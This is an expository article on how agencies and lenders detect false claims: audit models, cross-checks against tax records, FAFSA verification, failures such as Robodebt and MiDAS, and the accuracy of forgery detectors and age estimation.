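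*Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2024) models an agency that does not commit to an audit policy in advance. The agency sees each claim and audits it only if it expects the audit to bring in more than it costs. If an audit costs $50 and catching a lie brings in $500 in savings and fines, the agency will audit a type of claim only when more than 10% of such claims are false. Applicants know this, so they lie just rarely enough to avoid audits. The agency ends up auditing nobody, but the threat of audits still limits fraud. Cheaper audits or higher fines would lower the 10% threshold.

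Jalota and colleagues applied their model to a programme that pays the commuting costs of federal employees in Washington, D.C., and from which people fraudulently claimed at least $17 million in 2006. They calculated that audits could greatly reduce the fraud at a low overall cost. But they simulated the employees' responses, and it is hard to see how thousands of employees who don't know each other would settle on exactly the right amount of lying.

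Applicants who don't know the audit rate will act on what they believe it is. If they think the lender in the earlier example audits 5% of claims, they will fake their assets even if the real rate is 20%. A lender also has to learn how much its applicants gain from lying and how much they would lose if caught. It can try different audit rates and watch the results, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this may be slow. In the worst case with a single feature, the lender needs roughly eight times as many applicants to halve its average loss from choosing the wrong rate.

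The models also assume that people lie whenever they expect to gain from it. Most television owners in Indonesia hid nothing, so many people will be honest at audit rates far below the break-even level. Others give wrong answers for reasons that a penalty won't change. In the basic audit model, anyone whose answers don't match the truth fails the audit. That would include the people in King County who hid their illness or drug use out of pride, so an agency could fine people who had gained nothing by hiding the truth.

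### Field experiments with warnings

Blais and Bacher (2007), in *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*, tested a threat of punishment on real insurance customers. Four insurers sent a letter about the penalties for fraud to a randomly chosen group of people claiming for a theft from their home, and handled the other claims as usual. The letter arrived while people could still exaggerate their losses, and those who received it were less likely to do so.

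An earlier article by Bacher and Blais reported weaker results. People in the control group tended to claim more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the effect seemed to depend on the claimant, the amount and how suspicious the insurer's expert was. Both studies tested a warning, not a change in the audit rate or the fine. They suggest that a well-timed reminder can reduce lying, but they don't show whether people weigh the two risks as the models assume.

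There is even less evidence that very heavy penalties work. Under one rule of insurance law, a customer who lies about part of a claim loses all of it. Richards, in *The Forfeiture Rule and Deterrence*, notes that courts have defended this rule for decades because they believe it deters fraud, but that nobody has shown it does.

Threats have had mixed results in debt collection. In one of their two large randomized trials with people who owed money, Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues tested nine new versions of a collection agency's letter, some with deterrent wording. None worked better than the original, and several seemed to work worse. Burlig and Sudarshan (2026), in *Paying for power*, studied 30,000 Indian households that were behind on their electricity bills and found that the response to a threat depended on who delivered it. A debtor can't hide a debt that the company already has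 on file, so these trials are only indirect evidence about lying. Still, they give an agency good reason to test a warning on some applicants before relying on it.

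## Cross-checking answers against independent records

It is hard for applicants to lie about a salary that an employer has reported or a debt already on file. A decision-maker can check every application against such records, at a much lower cost per case than an audit. But the computer has to find the right person's record, and a difference between the record and the answer doesn't always mean the applicant lied.

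### Finding the right record

If both files contain the same identity number, the computer can use it to find the matching record, though one mistyped digit may lead to a stranger's record or to none. Without a shared number, it has to compare details such as names and birth dates, which clerks get wrong and people sometimes change.

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method for judging whether two records belong to the same person. For each field, they divide how often two records of the same person agree by how often the records of two different people agree. The higher this ratio, the more strongly an agreement suggests that the records belong together. They calculate the ratio for a disagreement in the same way, using the rates of disagreement.

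| Field | Agrees for the same person | Agrees for two strangers | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.05 |
| Date of birth | 98% | 0.004% | 24,500 | 0.02 |
| First name | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 |

Suppose exactly one of a million records belongs to the applicant. Before any comparison, the odds that any given record is the applicant's are about one to a million. If the surname, birth date and first name all agree, the program multiplies those odds by 950, 24,500 and 90, which gives about 2,100 to 1 in favour. If the surname and birth date agree but the first name differs, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1, so roughly 30% of such links are wrong. If an applicant changed her surname when she married, her old record matches only on first name and birth date, and the program calculates only a 10% probability that it is hers.

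The agency has to decide how probable a link must be before it uses the record. Raising this minimum attaches strangers' incomes to fewer applicants but leaves more people who have changed their names without a record. The multiplication also assumes that agreement in one field is unrelated to agreement in another, which is false for twins.

### Comparing the same income over the same period

Even a correct link can produce a false mismatch. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half of the year and then loses the job. They claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully report no earnings. The tax file correctly shows an annual income of $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, a computer that relies on the average will calculate an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, even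 though the person owes nothing.

The definition of income may also differ between the record and the question. Federal Student Aid's *Verification, Updates, and Corrections*, the US government's rules for checking students' aid applications, gives the example of a student who filed a joint tax return and then divorced. Her application states an income of $56,500, which matches the return but is wrong because it includes her former husband's income. The college corrects it to $26,100 by adding her own wages of $25,900 to half of the $400 in interest from their joint account. If she had given the correct figure herself, comparing it with the tax return would have made it look as if she was hiding $30,400.

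Small differences are common even when the definitions match, because people round their incomes or forget a bonus. A decision-maker therefore sets a tolerance, the largest difference it will ignore. Suppose the differences between honest applicants' stated monthly incomes and the record follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of $100. A tolerance of $100 flags 32% of honest applicants, while $200 flags about 5% and $300 flags 0.3%. But an applicant who knows the tolerance is $300 can overstate their monthly income by $300 without being flagged.

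The student aid rules set a much tighter limit. If a selected student's documents show that a dollar amount is wrong by $25 or more, the college must submit a correction. Once it corrects one item, it must also correct any smaller errors. A limit this tight is practical because the form requires figures from particular lines of a tax return, so an honest applicant only has to copy them correctly.

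### Using the record instead of the answer

A decision-maker that trusts a record can use it instead of asking the applicant, as Allegheny County did for most of its housing assessments. The applicant then can't misreport the answer, but may also never notice an error in the record.

If the decision-maker still asks the question and compares the answer with the record, a mismatch can reveal an error in either. The decision-maker must then choose whether to correct the answer automatically, ask the applicant to explain, send the case to staff or refuse the application. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a summary by the US Congress's audit agency, proposes letting the tax authority correct discrepancies between a return and sources such as government databases, with safeguards. This would burden people less than an audit and could help those who had claimed too little.

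### Tax returns with and without outside reports

Tax returns give the best-known evidence on how people answer when someone else has already reported the same fact. American employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker, but households generally don't report what they paid a plumber. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy, while the misreporting rate is about 55% for income on which the IRS gets little or no outside information. Both figures are shares of dollars, not of taxpayers.

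Income with little or no outside reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax that people failed to report for 2022, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. These figures are projections that apply the compliance measured by audits of 2014–2016 returns to the incomes people reported in 2022, according to IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). The steady 85% compliance rate that IRS (2024) announced is therefore largely a result of assuming that compliance had not changed, and is not evidence that taxpayers' behaviour stayed the same.

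The IRS planned to publish new estimates in autumn 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that they had still not appeared by mid-November 2026. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates annual losses from tax fraud at $116–304 billion, using data from 2018 to 2024. This is an amount of money lost to fraud, so it can't be used to update the misreporting rates for different kinds of income.

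Tax withholding, as well as outside reporting, may explain why people report wages so accurately. Employers withhold tax from wages before paying them, so a worker who hides wages has already paid much of the tax. IRS figures partly separate the two effects. The misreporting rate is 1% for income with both outside reporting and withholding, 6% for income with outside reporting alone, and 55% for income with little or no reporting. Most of the drop from 55% to 1% therefore occurs even without withholding.

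The people who earn these kinds of income also differ. Some may choose self-employment partly because it makes income easier to hide. Self-employed people also have to work out their business expenses, so they have more chances to make honest mistakes.

The audits could exaggerate or understate the difference. An auditor can find missing wages in the employer's report, but cash from a customer may leave no record. The IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors missed, and GAO warns that the IRS doesn't know whether that estimate is too high or too low. The IRS also assumes that auditors' corrections never overstate what people failed to report, even when the taxpayer didn't respond to the audit. Some people who reported honestly but ignored the auditor's letters may therefore count as misreporters.

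### An audit experiment in Denmark

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested these explanations with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The first round of audits found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, compared with about 40% of the income that only the taxpayer was responsible for reporting. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was modest.

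The study randomly assigned audits and letters, but not which people had income reported by outside sources, so the difference between 0.3% and 40% could still reflect different kinds of people. The responses to the audits and letters are more informative. Both increased self-reported income the next year, but neither changed the income people reported when the authority already had a record of it. If people had been reporting all their income out of honesty, a threat would not have changed what they reported. The results suggest that many people report accurately when they expect a lie to fail, but hide some income when they don't.

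Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates only slightly increased evasion of self-reported income. The opportunity to hide income seems to have mattered more than the gain from hiding an extra dollar. This is encouraging for a lender that can check salaries against payroll records, but it gives no reason to trust the same borrower's statement about cash earnings.

The American and Danish results also depend on outside reporters who have little reason to lie. An employer who pays partly in cash can leave the cash out of the report, and a worker who agrees to this will give a matching answer. Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if they could have planned it together.

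### Student aid based on tax records

American students apply for federal grants and loans on the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). Families used to enter their incomes themselves or choose to import them from the IRS. A law passed in 2019 let the Department of Education get the figures directly from the IRS. Applicants, and any parents or spouses whose finances count, must now consent to the transfer for the student to receive federal aid. They can't see or change the transferred figures, which count as verified, according to Federal Student Aid.

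Some questions still need an answer from the family. If someone moves retirement savings from one account to another, the tax data don't show that this was only a transfer, so the person has to state the amount. Family size comes from the tax return, but applicants can update it, and those who do may have to provide a signed list of family members.

The department also selects some applications for verification, in which the college asks for documents. It chooses applications likely to contain errors that would affect the amount of aid, but has not published the formula. *A Stumbling Block on the Road to College* (Oster, Wiederspan and DesJardins, 2020) covers 172,903 Iowans who first applied between the 2012–13 and 2016–17 school years. The department selected 57% of those eligible for a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students from poorer families, but only about 7% of the others.

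It makes sense to check mainly the students who look eligible for a Pell Grant, because a family that hides income to get one will look eligible on its form, and a false answer that leaves a student ineligible gains no grant. But most of the families who look poor presumably are poor, and they have to do most of the paperwork. Federal Student Aid's *2026-27 FAFSA Verification-Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Tax Return Transcript Matrix* (2026) reports that the Department of Education has "significantly reduced" selection in recent years, but gives no percentage.

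### Students who don't finish verification

Verification can take a grant away from a student whose answers were all true. A student who misses the final deadline for sending documents loses the Pell Grant for the whole year and must return any Pell money already received. In one of Federal Student Aid's examples, a student receives aid in the autumn and corrects his form in December. Because of the correction, he is selected for verification, but he doesn't send the documents. He must repay the autumn grant, and the college cancels his spring aid.

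*The impact of federal administrative burdens on college enrollment* (Gurantz and Tsai, 2023) cites research that found about 28% of applicants selected for verification in 2017–18 did not finish it. Some applicants don't realize that documents are missing, and others can't get proof of income from their parents. Each college may also ask for different documents.

Nobody knows how many of the students who dropped out were entitled to a grant. Earlier studies found that fewer than 10% of selected students lost their eligibility for a Pell Grant. If the 28 in every 100 who drop out resembled the rest, at least 25 of them would have remained eligible. The true number is probably lower, because students who lied have more reason to drop out and some students decide not to go to college. Still, Gurantz and Tsai report that most of the aid lost in earlier studies was lost because verification was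 unfinished, not because of large corrections to students' finances.

Researchers disagree about whether verification keeps people out of college. Jason Lee and colleagues found that selection for verification reduced the chance of starting college straight after high school by 3.8 percentage points, and by 5.8 points for students from underrepresented groups (described in DeBaun, 2021). Earlier estimates ranged from 2 to 6 points. In California, Gurantz and Tsai found a drop of only 0.1 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

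Students weren't selected for verification at random in any of these studies, so each study compared selected students with similar ones who weren't selected. Gurantz and Tsai had the income families reported on their first form, before any corrections from verification. Lee and colleagues had only the broad income bands students reported when they took a college entrance test. Gurantz and Tsai also applied the Iowa study's method to their own data and reproduced its negative result, which disappeared when they used their preferred method. This makes the small estimate more convincing, at least for California. Public colleges there are relatively cheap and the state gives generous grants, so losing federal aid might do more harm elsewhere.

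In California, selection for verification reduced the share of students who received a state grant by 5 percentage points, or 12%. Selected students lost an average of $118 in Pell Grants, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study Shows That FAFSA Verification Doesn't Lead to Lower Enrollment*. That small average could hide large individual losses if, for example, 3 in every 100 selected students lost a $4,000 grant and the rest lost nothing.

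Verification may not save enough to justify the work. Gurantz and Tsai cite estimates that it costs colleges $500 million and saves taxpayers about $428 million by correcting forms. This comparison leaves out the students' time, but it also leaves out any lies that the threat of verification prevents. Some errors also hurt the applicant. An older study they cite found overpayments of 9% and underpayments of 6%, so checks can reveal that a student should get more.

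### Old records, missing people and lies that move elsewhere

A record can be correct and still be out of date. Aid for 2026–27 depends on income in 2024, so the tax file can't show that a parent lost a job in 2025. Colleges can adjust the figures for special circumstances, but if the department has selected the student for verification, Federal Student Aid requires the college to finish that first.

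The tax file may also miss a correction. If a family files an amended tax return, the IRS still sends the original figures, and the form doesn't show that they have been amended. The college has to correct them if it knows about the amendment, but it doesn't have to ask. A family whose original return understated its income could therefore receive too much aid without giving a false answer on the form. An original return that overstated income could likewise leave a family with too little aid.

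Some people have no usable record. The IRS can't transfer data for victims of tax-related identity theft, so they must provide a signed copy of their tax return and proof that the IRS knows about the theft. People who earned too little to file a return must provide wage statements and a signed account of their other income if the college checks them. As with blank answers, a lender that treats a missing record as a warning sign penalizes honest people, but ignoring it gives liars a reason to claim they have no record.

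Cross-checking one item can also lead people to lie about another. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied this in Ecuador, where the tax authority notified firms by letter that outside records showed more revenue than they had declared. Many firms then raised their declared revenue, often to the exact amount in the letter. But they claimed higher costs too, which were harder to check. Reported costs rose by 96 cents for every extra dollar of reported revenue, so the government collected little extra tax.

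The FAFSA has a similar gap. It asks about families' assets as well as their income, but the department's standard list of items to verify doesn't include savings or investments. A family that can't hide its wages could still understate its savings, unless the college decides to check them. There is no comparable measurement of how many families do this.

Applicants can also use someone else's record. A tax file can confirm what a named person earned, but not that this person is the one applying, so matching income more accurately does nothing to stop this kind of fraud. In 2026 the Department of Education screened forms already submitted and selected about 300,000 for checks of both identity and finances, according to Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026).

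### Robodebt, MiDAS and child benefit

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the averaging mistake described earlier on a national scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government spread people's annual incomes from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported while on benefits. It then asked them to disprove the resulting debts, some of which dated back years. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

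These figures don't give an error rate, because some of the people may have owed something and averages couldn't show who did. The annual tax data were mostly sound, and the main fault was inferring a fortnight's income from a year's. The government had also removed a safeguard by no longer having staff investigate such discrepancies before it claimed a debt.

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS issued fraud accusations as well as demands for repayment. From October 2013 to August 2015, it searched for discrepancies between unemployment claims and employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread wages evenly over weeks in which a person hadn't worked. It sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits.

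The state later reviewed these decisions, and Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

| Who decided | Fraud decisions | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The main faults were the inferences from averaged wages and from silence, which in most cases nobody reviewed before the state accused someone. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. The error rate with human involvement was still 44%, so a staff member who merely confirms the computer's conclusion offers little protection.

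The experience of American students shows why silence is poor evidence of misreporting. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 people, of whom 200 are misreporting. A cross-check flags 190 of the misreporters and 490 (5%) of the honest people, and the agency asks everyone flagged to explain. If none of the flagged misreporters reply, and 28% of the flagged honest people don't either, an agency that treats silence as an admission would wrongly punish 137 of the 327 people who didn't reply.

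In 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, used incomplete travel records to look for families who had moved abroad and were no longer entitled to child benefit. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families whose records seemed to show that they had left the country and not come back. Some had returned by a route that the records missed, such as a flight to Dublin followed by a drive to Northern Ireland. Others had booked a trip but never travelled. HMRC later found that more than half of the families were still eligible.

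The data left out journeys, and HMRC wrongly treated a missing return journey as evidence of emigration. It had dropped a check against its own payroll records, which could have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. It suspended payments first and left families to prove where they lived.

Even fairly complete travel records can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 100,000 families travel abroad and 500 of them stay there. If the records miss only 1% of the returns, an agency relying on them will flag 995 families who came home as well as the 500 who didn't, so 67% of the flagged families live in Britain. Suppose recent payslips then clear 80% of the families who came home and none of those who emigrated. That leaves 199 families at home and 500 abroad, which reduces the share wrongly flagged to 28%. An agency that stopped all the remaining payments without asking would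 still wrongly cut off those 199 families.

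## Checking documents, selfies and professional claims

The families whose child benefit HMRC stopped had to prove they still lived in Britain. Lenders, websites and AI companies also ask for proof when they have no independent record. A borrower sends a payslip, a teenager looks into a phone camera, and a security researcher uploads an identity card. In each case the person being checked supplies the proof, so someone who would lie on a form may also send false proof.

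Often a second classifier judges the proof, sorting payslips into "genuine" and "forged" or faces into "adult" and "child". Suppose 1,000 people claim an income high enough for a loan, and 100 of them lie and send forged payslips. If the document check catches 60 of the forgeries and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 genuine payslips, the lender has 895 "verified" applicants, 40 of whom lied. If the lender then audits verified applicants less often, those 40 are less likely to be caught than if the lender had never asked for payslips.

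### Altered loan documents in Australia

It is hard to know how many borrowers alter their documents. Martin (2026), in *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*, reports that 18% of 1,018 people surveyed said they had used AI to create or alter paperwork for a home loan. The most common documents were bank statements (10%), followed by employment documents (9%) and payslips or other proof of income (6%). OurTop10, a research platform, sponsored the survey, and its head of research wants lenders to be able to check incomes against tax data.

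These answers are not admissions of fraud, because the survey did not separate people who prepared truthful documents from people who falsified them (Information Age, *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents*, 2026). *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) cites Christa Malkin, a manager at the mortgage group AFG, who said that using AI could mean anything from tidying up a cover letter to inventing a bank statement. One of Australia's two main brokers' associations said it could not verify the 18%, though the figure fitted what its members reported (Martin, *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*, 2026).

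The age breakdown is also odd. It gives 56% for people aged 14 to 29 and 36% for those aged 30 to 45. Suppose a fifth of the sample was in the younger group and three tenths in the older one, roughly their share of Australian adults. The total would then be 22% even if nobody over 45 had used AI. Either the sample contained fewer young people than that, or the percentages refer to a smaller group, such as people who had applied for a loan.

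People other than applicants may also be involved, as officials were in Colombia. Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, reports that in August 2026 Australia's financial crime agency said it had referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to the authorities after analysing suspected fraud at ten major banks. A lender that looks only for dishonest applicants could therefore miss much of the problem.

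### What human reviewers notice

Richard Atkinson, the fraud chief in Tchetchenian's article, said that identifying forged income documents by manual review was now "nearing on impossible". His employer, the credit bureau Experian, sells fraud checks to lenders, so it benefits if lenders believe him.

In a small test for *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers belonging to one person. They used AI to replace the name, address and account numbers with those of three invented applicants. Three people who had worked in loan processing each reviewed one applicant's documents. Nobody told them that anything was forged. The reviewers gave a reason that pointed to a real alteration in only 14 of their 132 judgements (11%).

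All 14 came from mismatched identifying numbers, such as two different account numbers on one statement. The editing software had made these mistakes, and the researchers knowingly left them in.

| Mismatched numbers in the file | Judgements | Judgements that noticed a real alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between this document and another | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

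The reviewers' complaints about appearance were all mistaken. In seven judgements they said a savings statement looked cropped, edited or inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout. They suspected three other documents only because of unusual but true contents, such as an empty account. Honest applicants with the same bank or an empty account could have faced the same suspicion.

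A program could compare account numbers across a whole application, but it might also flag honest people who have several accounts or have recently moved. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen. They included no genuine documents, so their study also can't show how often the human reviewers would mistake a genuine document for a forgery. The study had only three reviewers, and its authors work for Scam.ai, a company that develops forgery detectors.

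The forgeries changed the names on the documents but not the amounts. A borrower who inflates their own salary has to make the new figure match the tax deducted and the payments into the bank. Malkin said that altered documents usually fail on details like these. Reviewers might therefore catch inflated salaries more often than they caught false names, but this study didn't test that.

### Software that looks for forgeries

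Forgery detectors search an image for traces that editing leaves behind. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them, without further training, on eight collections of receipts, identity cards and other images containing text. Many ranked altered pixels above unaltered ones fairly well, with an AUC of at least 76%. But at the usual threshold, their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision, were close to zero.

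The main reason is that a forger has to change very little of a document. In the test collections, altered areas covered 0.3–4% of the image, compared with 10–30% in the photographs that researchers normally use. Suppose a detector marks 80% of altered pixels and 5% of unaltered ones. If a fifth of a million-pixel photograph is altered, 80% of the pixels the detector marks are actually altered. If 1% of a payslip image of the same size is altered, the detector marks 8,000 altered pixels and 49,500 unaltered ones, so only 14% of its marks are correct.

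In the cases Zhao and colleagues tested, choosing a new threshold from just ten sample documents closed 39–55% of the gap between the usual threshold's F1 score and the best possible one. But all eight document collections date from before people used generative AI to edit documents.

AI edits are harder to find. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. A general forgery detector had an AUC of 75% on these images, compared with 96% on an older test. A detector built for documents fell from 98% to 56%, and the language model GPT-4o scored 51%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

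Scam.ai also had a researcher on both of these studies. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Chinese universities and the search company Baidu, reported similar results. They tested nine detectors on equal numbers of real and AI-made or AI-edited documents, so guessing would be right half the time. The detectors' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 70%.

The nine detectors did worst on edited files that had never been on paper. Most banks now issue statements in this digital form. On these files, the detector with the best average score across all the tests was right only 36–39% of the time. A score below 50% means the detector flagged a larger share of the real documents than of the edited ones.

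Fu and colleagues attributed part of the problem to detectors usually examining the middle of an image, which in a document may be blank paper with few traces of editing. They trained their own detector, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 79% when it examined the area with the most text. Training it on documents instead of photographs raised this to 85%. It still did no better than guessing on one of the two sets of edited digital files.

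A detector with 85% accuracy would still wrongly flag many honest borrowers. Suppose that 2,000 people each send a payslip, that 100 of the payslips are forged, and that the detector correctly classifies 85% of the forged ones and 85% of the genuine ones. It flags 85 forgeries and 285 genuine payslips, so 77% of the people it flags are honest. A lender could use such a detector to decide which borrowers to question, but it makes too many mistakes to be used for refusing loans.

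### Data from the bank or the employer

Lenders can avoid forged files by getting the data directly from its source. A lender can fetch a borrower's transactions from the bank through "open banking", in which customers instruct their bank to share data with another company. Employment verification services do the same for salaries. The borrower approves the transfer but never handles the data, so there is no document to alter.

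Fetched data can be genuine and still mislead, as when a borrower connects one account but does not mention debts at another bank. Malkin warned that some fraud consists of real transactions arranged to give a false impression, which only careful questioning will expose. She added that fetched data can show that the figures are genuine, but not that they are complete.

Australian banks and brokers have also asked the government for access to the tax records of borrowers who consent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cracked the Mortgage Verification System*. Angel Zhong, a finance professor, told Information Age that consent means little if people can't get a mortgage without giving it. She also worried that lenders would use the data for marketing or pricing.

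Zhong prefers a system in which the lender submits a borrower's stated income and learns only whether it broadly matches the tax record. The tax office would have to limit repeat questions, because a lender could otherwise try one figure after another and narrow down the exact income, just as a fraud ring can find a secret cut-off.

### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature lets a lender check whether a bank statement supplied by a borrower has been altered since the bank signed it. The bank's software reduces the statement to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one digit. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The lender calculates the hash again from the file it received and uses the bank's public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If someone has changed $2,000 to $3,000, the test fails.

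This test doesn't depend on finding traces of editing, so better editing tools don't weaken it. The lender also doesn't need a connection to the borrower's account, and the borrower can see exactly what they are sending. But an honest person who prints and scans a statement loses the signature. The lender's software also has to check the file properly, because changes can be hidden inside signed PDFs, according to research cited by Ren and colleagues.

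A valid digital signature proves that a particular bank or employer issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, because a dishonest employer can sign a false payslip. It also doesn't prove that the sender is the person named in the file.

Signatures would help most if nearly every bank and employer used them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 50 of them forge a payslip. If 70% of the honest applicants have employers that sign payslips, 665 send a signed one. The other 285 honest applicants and all 50 forgers send unsigned ones, so about 15% of the unsigned payslips are forged, compared with 5% of all payslips. The lender has fewer documents to examine closely, but people who work for small employers face most of the suspicion.

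### Three ways to check an age

Websites that have to keep children out face the same choice between weak proof and burdensome proof.

| Method | What the user supplies | How a child can be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | A date | The child gives a false date |
| Age estimation | A face, a voice or hand movements | The software judges the child to be older |
| Identity document | A card or passport, usually with a selfie | The check accepts a false document or someone else's |

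A stated birth date is a self-reported feature that users can easily change, so it stops only children who answer honestly. Age estimation doesn't need a name or a document, but it gives only a probable age. A document gives an exact birth date but reveals who the person is, and some adults don't have one.

### Estimating age from a face

Researchers measure these systems by their mean absolute error, the average number of years by which their estimates are off. Five systems in a 2025 presentation by NIST, the US standards agency, had mean errors between 3.0 and 5.5 years. When the systems could also use an earlier photo of the same person at a known age, the range fell to between 2.0 and 3.8 years.

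An average error of three years matters most for people near the age limit. The next table shows the share of people who would pass at three cut-offs, assuming that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age.

| True age | Pass if judged 18 or over | Pass if judged 21 or over | Pass if judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 6% | under 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 14% | 2% |
| 19 | 60% | 30% | 6% |
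| 22 | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 30 | over 99% | 99% | 91% |

With a cut-off of 18, two in five 17-year-olds get in. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops almost all of them but also turns away 94% of 19-year-olds, who then have to prove their age in another way. The gap between the legal age and the cut-off is called a buffer, and it works like the stricter cut-off that protected the lender from false points.

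NIST tests a cut-off of 25 by measuring the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom a system judges to be older than 25 (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, 2024). In the first round, in 2024, that share ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on photos from immigration interviews (Biometric Update, *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*). On photos taken at border crossings, the lowest rate was 13.0%. NIST (2026) describes the border photos as webcam images that often have poor lighting or a turned head, which are also common faults in selfies.

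By May 2026 the lowest rate had fallen to 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is a large improvement in two years, but it is the best system's result, not a typical one. Officials also took the photos, and the people in them had no reason to look older. NIST says its tests don't cover checks for fake faces or the other proof a site may accept instead. A child trying to get past the system may therefore succeed more often than these rates suggest.

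Separating younger children from teenagers is harder still. In October 2024 a system from the company Yoti had the best result for 13- to 16-year-olds, but it placed only 57% of them in that age range, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The system also placed about 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that range.

### Australia's trial

Australia tested age checks before it banned under-16s from major social media platforms. In the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025), the best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. These errors are not directly comparable with NIST's results because the people and photos were different. At an age limit of 18, most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92%, but only when the estimated age was 19 or more. That figure excludes the people whose estimates were closest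 to the limit, who are the hardest to classify.

The report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age. It recommends setting a buffer and using another method to check people who fall inside it. Some systems were also less accurate for older adults, for people who weren't white, and for women and girls close to an age limit, so these groups would have to show documents more often.

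The Australian Government concluded from the trial that age checks are effective (*Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*). The chair of a digital rights group resigned from the advisory board over the trial's preliminary report, and Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released* repeats the group's charge that evidence contradicted some of that report's claims. The company that ran the trial also certifies age-check products, so it has an interest in a market for them.

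### Identity documents and selfies

Checking an identity document avoids guessing, provided the software can recognize a fake. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document checkers on real identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes, four rejected too many real documents, and only one did well on both measures. Another rejected more than 97% of real documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

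The system with the fewest false rejections rejected 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. If 100 out of 10,000 documents were fake, it would accept about 14 fakes and reject about 59 real documents. About 40% of the people it rejected would be honest.

In an earlier government test of document checkers, officials withheld the exact error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, although one official called the rates "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. This secrecy protects the systems, but it also keeps buyers from knowing which ones work well.

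Forgery detectors did even worse on the imitation identity cards in *FantasyID* (2025). With thresholds meant to flag 10% of genuine cards, they missed close to half of the altered ones. But Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that image generators could imitate a document's general look but not the features that forensic experts examine, and suggested that people may overestimate the danger. The generators' limitation helps only if the check examines those features, some of which may not show in a phone photo. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of this research, argues that visual inspection alone should not count as strong proof.

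A genuine document may also belong to someone else, so many services compare its photo with a selfie. In the same government programme, 10 of 16 photo-matching systems met the minimum standards and 5 met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A third check, called liveness detection, tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The best of 18 systems let through none of the attacks in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The document check therefore seems to be the weakest of the three.

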